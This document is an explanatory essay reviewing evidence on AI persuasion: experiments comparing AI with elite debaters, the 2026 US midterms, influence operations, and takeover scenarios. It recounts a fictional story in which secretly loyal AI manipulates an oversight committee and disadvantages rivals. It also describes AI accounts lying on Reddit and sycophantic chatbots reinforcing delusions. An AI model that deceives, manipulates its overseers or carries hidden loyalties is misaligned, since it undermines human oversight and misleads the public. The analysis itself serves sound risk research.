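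This is a good objection to the idea that propagandists could change a society by flooding it with text, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot that someone chooses to talk to every day, because it already has their attention. *Book Review*, on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, quotes Mercier's view that changing a mind takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An AI assistant that had given someone good advice for two years would have the trust and the expertise, and it could use them to support a bad argument. The reviewer also thinks that Mercier underestimates how often deception works.

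Mercier's evidence fits the prediction of stickier ideologies in Kokotajlo's third step better than the prediction of fewer ones. If people mostly reject what they do not already believe, it will be hard to convert them to a new ideology. But it should be easier to keep an ideology's existing followers, because they want to hear that they are right.

### A flood of falsehood or control by a few

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) lists persuasion among the ways people could deliberately misuse AI. They expect AI to produce disinformation tailored to each reader and to talk with millions of people at once. They also worry that whoever controls a chatbot marketed as a friend or lover could exploit the user's trust to pass on lies that the user would doubt from a stranger. Hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for such chatbots.

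Persuasive AI could let a small part of society control what most people believe, whether access to it is open or restricted. If everyone can use it, falsehoods may become so common that people trust only a handful of authorities. If only a few governments or companies can use it, they can spread the account of events that suits them.

AI fact-checkers might not solve this. A government could build one that corrected common misconceptions and earned people's trust but gave false answers about human rights abuses. Even an honest one could leave the public dependent on a single system that might fail or be hacked.

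Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside fear that, in the extreme case, people could lose a shared sense of reality. People who cannot tell whom to trust could retreat into like-minded groups and treat everything from outside as a possible lie. Society would then struggle to cooperate on any problem, including the risks from AI.

This could happen even if the propaganda convinced nobody, because general distrust would be enough. Defences could add to the distrust if they taught people to doubt everything, but recent experiments are encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found no significant fall in people's overall trust in generative AI, and Guo and colleagues' lessons did not make people more cynical about true claims.

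Narrow access could also lead to a permanent dictatorship. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe a regime that combines persuasion with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dictators have always needed large numbers of officials, informers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could do much of their work. It could also help a regime survive the death of its leader, which is when many dictatorships have fallen. The regime's values might then never improve.

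In this account, surveillance and weapons are the main barriers to rebellion, while persuasion reduces the number of people who want to rebel. Persuasion matters more before the regime has full control, when it still needs votes, allies or obedient staff.

To strike a balance, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want AI companies to check who their customers are and limit access to dangerous abilities, and they want any extremely dangerous system to be under democratic control. This leaves open who would watch company insiders, who get access first.

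### A chief executive who takes over

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional story about that gap. It assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, that nobody else can reliably check what those goals are, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power.

In the story, the chief executive has private access to an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. In August 2027 he has copies of it secretly train the company's next models to be loyal to him. The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, but it is too late. When members of the committee consider seizing more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

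By late 2028 a more advanced model is advising nearly every ambitious person in the country. It writes the chief executive's speeches, gives his rivals slightly worse help, and adjusts social media so people see more good news about him. The chief executive becomes adviser to a new president and gradually fills the government with people loyal to him, until the president has no real power.

The team at AI Futures Project, which published the story, put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takes over first. These guesses cover every way it could happen, not only persuasion. In the story, the secret training is the decisive act, and persuasion turns that hidden advantage into public power.

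Readers of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* disagreed about whether persuasion could do even that. One doubted that slight media bias could multiply the chief executive's odds by more than ten. A tenfold increase would turn a chance of one in a thousand into about one in a hundred. This reader argued that TikTok could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power, and that anything stronger than a slight bias would alert the people who were losing. Another reader saw no way for an AI to go from nudging large groups to getting particular individuals to do particular things.

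In reply, a commenter compared the AI to an army. One robot would need extraordinary skill to defeat the US military, but a million robots with ordinary expert skill might succeed. Likewise, millions of copies of an AI that was only as good as the best human politicians could coordinate what they told everyone. Kastner added that the chief executive starts out powerful and famous. The first reader eventually put the chance of success above 50% if the AI was far better at politics than any human, but still doubted that a weaker one could succeed. TikTok is a fair comparison for media bias alone, but a poor one for an AI that also advises the candidate's opponents.

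AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent all this more easily than it could prevent an AI from developing dangerous aims of its own. It could require companies to be open about their work, monitor every employee in a way that even the chief executive cannot switch off, and ban private versions of an AI that obey any order. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders. Sharing them would prevent one person from having sole control without giving everyone access.

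The chief executive would also be taking a risk. He cannot inspect the AI's goals any better than the government can, so he cannot tell whether it is loyal to him or is using him and plans to turn on him later.

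## What experiments and real campaigns show so far

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, preregistered all four, recording its plans before collecting any data.

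In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

The AI faced increasingly strong human competition. The weakest group was a random sample of online survey workers. The next was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had entered a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, and the team paid them to research these in advance. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching,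 during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Everyone but the random survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

AI beat every group, as the table shows in percentage points (pp) on the agreement scale.

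| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages and make about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

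An earlier meta-analysis, published in December 2025 and cited by Linch, pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But the studies' results varied widely. According to Tadepalli, most of the variation came from which model the researchers used, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average that includes older models and single messages is a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model can be in conversation.

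Two large experiments published in 2025 had already found similar results. In one, which Simon describes, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models, and their views moved by about 10 points on average. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. In the other, AI models talked to voters during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

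### Why AI was ahead

The elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

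This tie means that, message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. It had not found arguments that nobody could resist, and it won at full speed by saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 when the team limited it to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the groups changed people's views.

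It is less clear why more claims help. Each one may persuade people a little more, or a long list may be more likely to include something that matters to the listener. People may also take the length as a sign that the case is strong. The team changed the length and the speed of the messages together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly failed to notice them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

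The tie is only partly reassuring about the risk of catastrophe. Someone guarding a dangerous AI could remove much of the advantage measured here by limiting it to short, slow messages. But companies are unlikely to limit a commercial chatbot this way, because its users want full answers at once. Even the slowed AI matched some of the world's best debaters, at a tiny fraction of the cost and without needing rest.

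### Whether the effects reach behaviour and last

People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

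Linch thinks this result overstates AI's ability, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donation decisions. The result also does not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest, since giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly goes against the giver's interest.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The team also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much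 these people gave.

A shift of 1.9 points is far from a change of allegiance, though any effect so long after a single short chat is notable. Some beliefs may change more durably. In a 2024 experiment that Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

The experiments also leave out many of the situations in which people persuade one another. The participants were volunteers who talked by text to strangers. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, as might people the listener already knew and trusted.

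### The 2026 midterm elections

If AI is this persuasive, its effects might be visible in elections, since any campaign can buy it. Tadepalli looked for such effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none.

AI should do best at texting, because texting most resembles the experiments. Campaigns of both parties used chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one although he told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that he was "personally pretty against AI". Few voters answered such texts. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported an even lower rate in an April race. A group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over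 10,000 replied, or about 1%.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells the service, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* He said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred messages. The response rate and the conversation count can both be right if the firm texts each person several times.

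These rates are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is once a conversation starts. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes the first text and that the AI takes over only when someone answers. A low response rate mainly shows that people dislike texts from campaigns.

Even if the experimental results carried over perfectly, the low response rate would make AI's effect too small to detect in a poll. If each of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin moved by 13 points, about as far as people did in the experiments, the average shift among all 1.1 million who received a text would be about 0.12 points. That would decide only an extremely close race, and Taylor won easily.

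Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms concerns advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, though Tadepalli applies the 90% to the spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed.

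The polls missed in the other direction. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that, the day after the election, the Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 13 points, compared with 8.9 in the final polling average.

This is good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a modest one. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the miss to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, which are unrelated to persuasion. Advertisements that had run for weeks would also have influenced the polls, so they need not have caused a late swing. The Republicans might have lost by more without them. Viewers also cannot argue with an advertisement made with AI or ask it questions, so the experiments on conversation give no reason to expect it to be unusually effective.

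### Getting people to listen

Foreign influence operations have also had little success, though their organisers have fewer scruples than most campaigners. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations described scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report dates from the early days of AI use in influence operations, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations.

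Tadepalli attributes the gap between the experiments and the real world to the participants. They volunteer to read long, detailed messages, whereas a real canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. They probably do not hold their opinions very strongly, or they would not take part. They also treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

Simon reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but not revolutionary, even though generating the AI's messages costs almost nothing.

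Linch discusses a case in which people did want to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users by how often they changed someone's mind. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion, and GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

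Linch thinks this suggests that laboratory tests may underestimate AI's persuasiveness, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting it deceive people as a real manipulator would. The case also fits Tadepalli's explanation, since everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear the other side.

Chatbots already have their users' attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign has equal access to persuasive AI, power could flow to its suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. The midterms did not test this possibility, and Tadepalli limits his claim to direct political messages and social media.

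### Long contact with a chatbot

The experiments also did not test what happens when someone talks to the same AI for months. The most worrying evidence on this comes from people who developed delusions or became dependent on a chatbot, in a few cases with fatal results. Their beliefs and behaviour changed far more than those of participants who discussed a policy for 14 minutes.

In such cases, the chatbot often reinforces an idea that the user brought to the conversation, by agreeing with it and helping to elaborate it. Linch counts this flattery, known as sycophancy, as persuasion, even though the AI may have no plan to change anyone's mind. But pushing someone further in a direction they already favour is easier than reversing their view, so these cases do not show that chatbots can persuade people of anything at all. People who are lonely or becoming ill may also be more likely to spend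 long hours with a chatbot, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the chatbot caused.

Still, experiments that report averages could easily miss effects of this kind. If a chatbot moved one user in a thousand by 50 points and no one else, the average would rise by 0.05 points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Yet if 100 million people used that chatbot, 100,000 of them would have changed their minds drastically. The true proportion is unknown, and Altman considers such cases very rare.

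Ordinary users might also change gradually. One conversation still had an effect of about two points after most of a year. A hundred conversations might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to the arguments and stop responding. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

### How persuasive AI is now

The people who study this evidence agree on most of the facts but disagree about which to give more weight. Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention and changing settled views to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. Linch is more worried about the future but almost as cautious about what AI can do now. Linch places AI's persuasive ability between expert and peak human levels in laboratory settings, but between the median human and the median professional in the real world.

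Linch bases the lower estimate partly on how businesses use AI. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted it about as quickly as other white-collar industries, and much more slowly than software engineering. If AI could already do much of a salesperson's or marketer's job as well as a professional, companies would probably be rushing to use it. This inference is reasonable, though firms may also be slow to trust a chatbot with their customers. Linch thinks most researchers in the field would rely more on the experiments and already consider AI weakly superhuman.

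AI companies have also differed from one another in how they treat the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the severe risks it tracks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. Both decisions came before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025.

Altman's forecast has come true on the narrowest reading. By May 2026, AI was better than any group of humans it had been tested against at changing a willing stranger's opinion by text, while people were still better at much other intellectual work. But this is only one kind of persuasion, and its effects mostly fade. Nobody has shown that AI can build a movement, run a long negotiation or keep a person's loyalty better than the best humans can.

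It is also uncertain whether AI will reach that broader level "well before" general superintelligence, as Altman expected. If fully automated AI research comes first, which Linch now thinks somewhat more likely than before, the period in which AI is superhuman at persuasion but not at most other things could be short or never happen.
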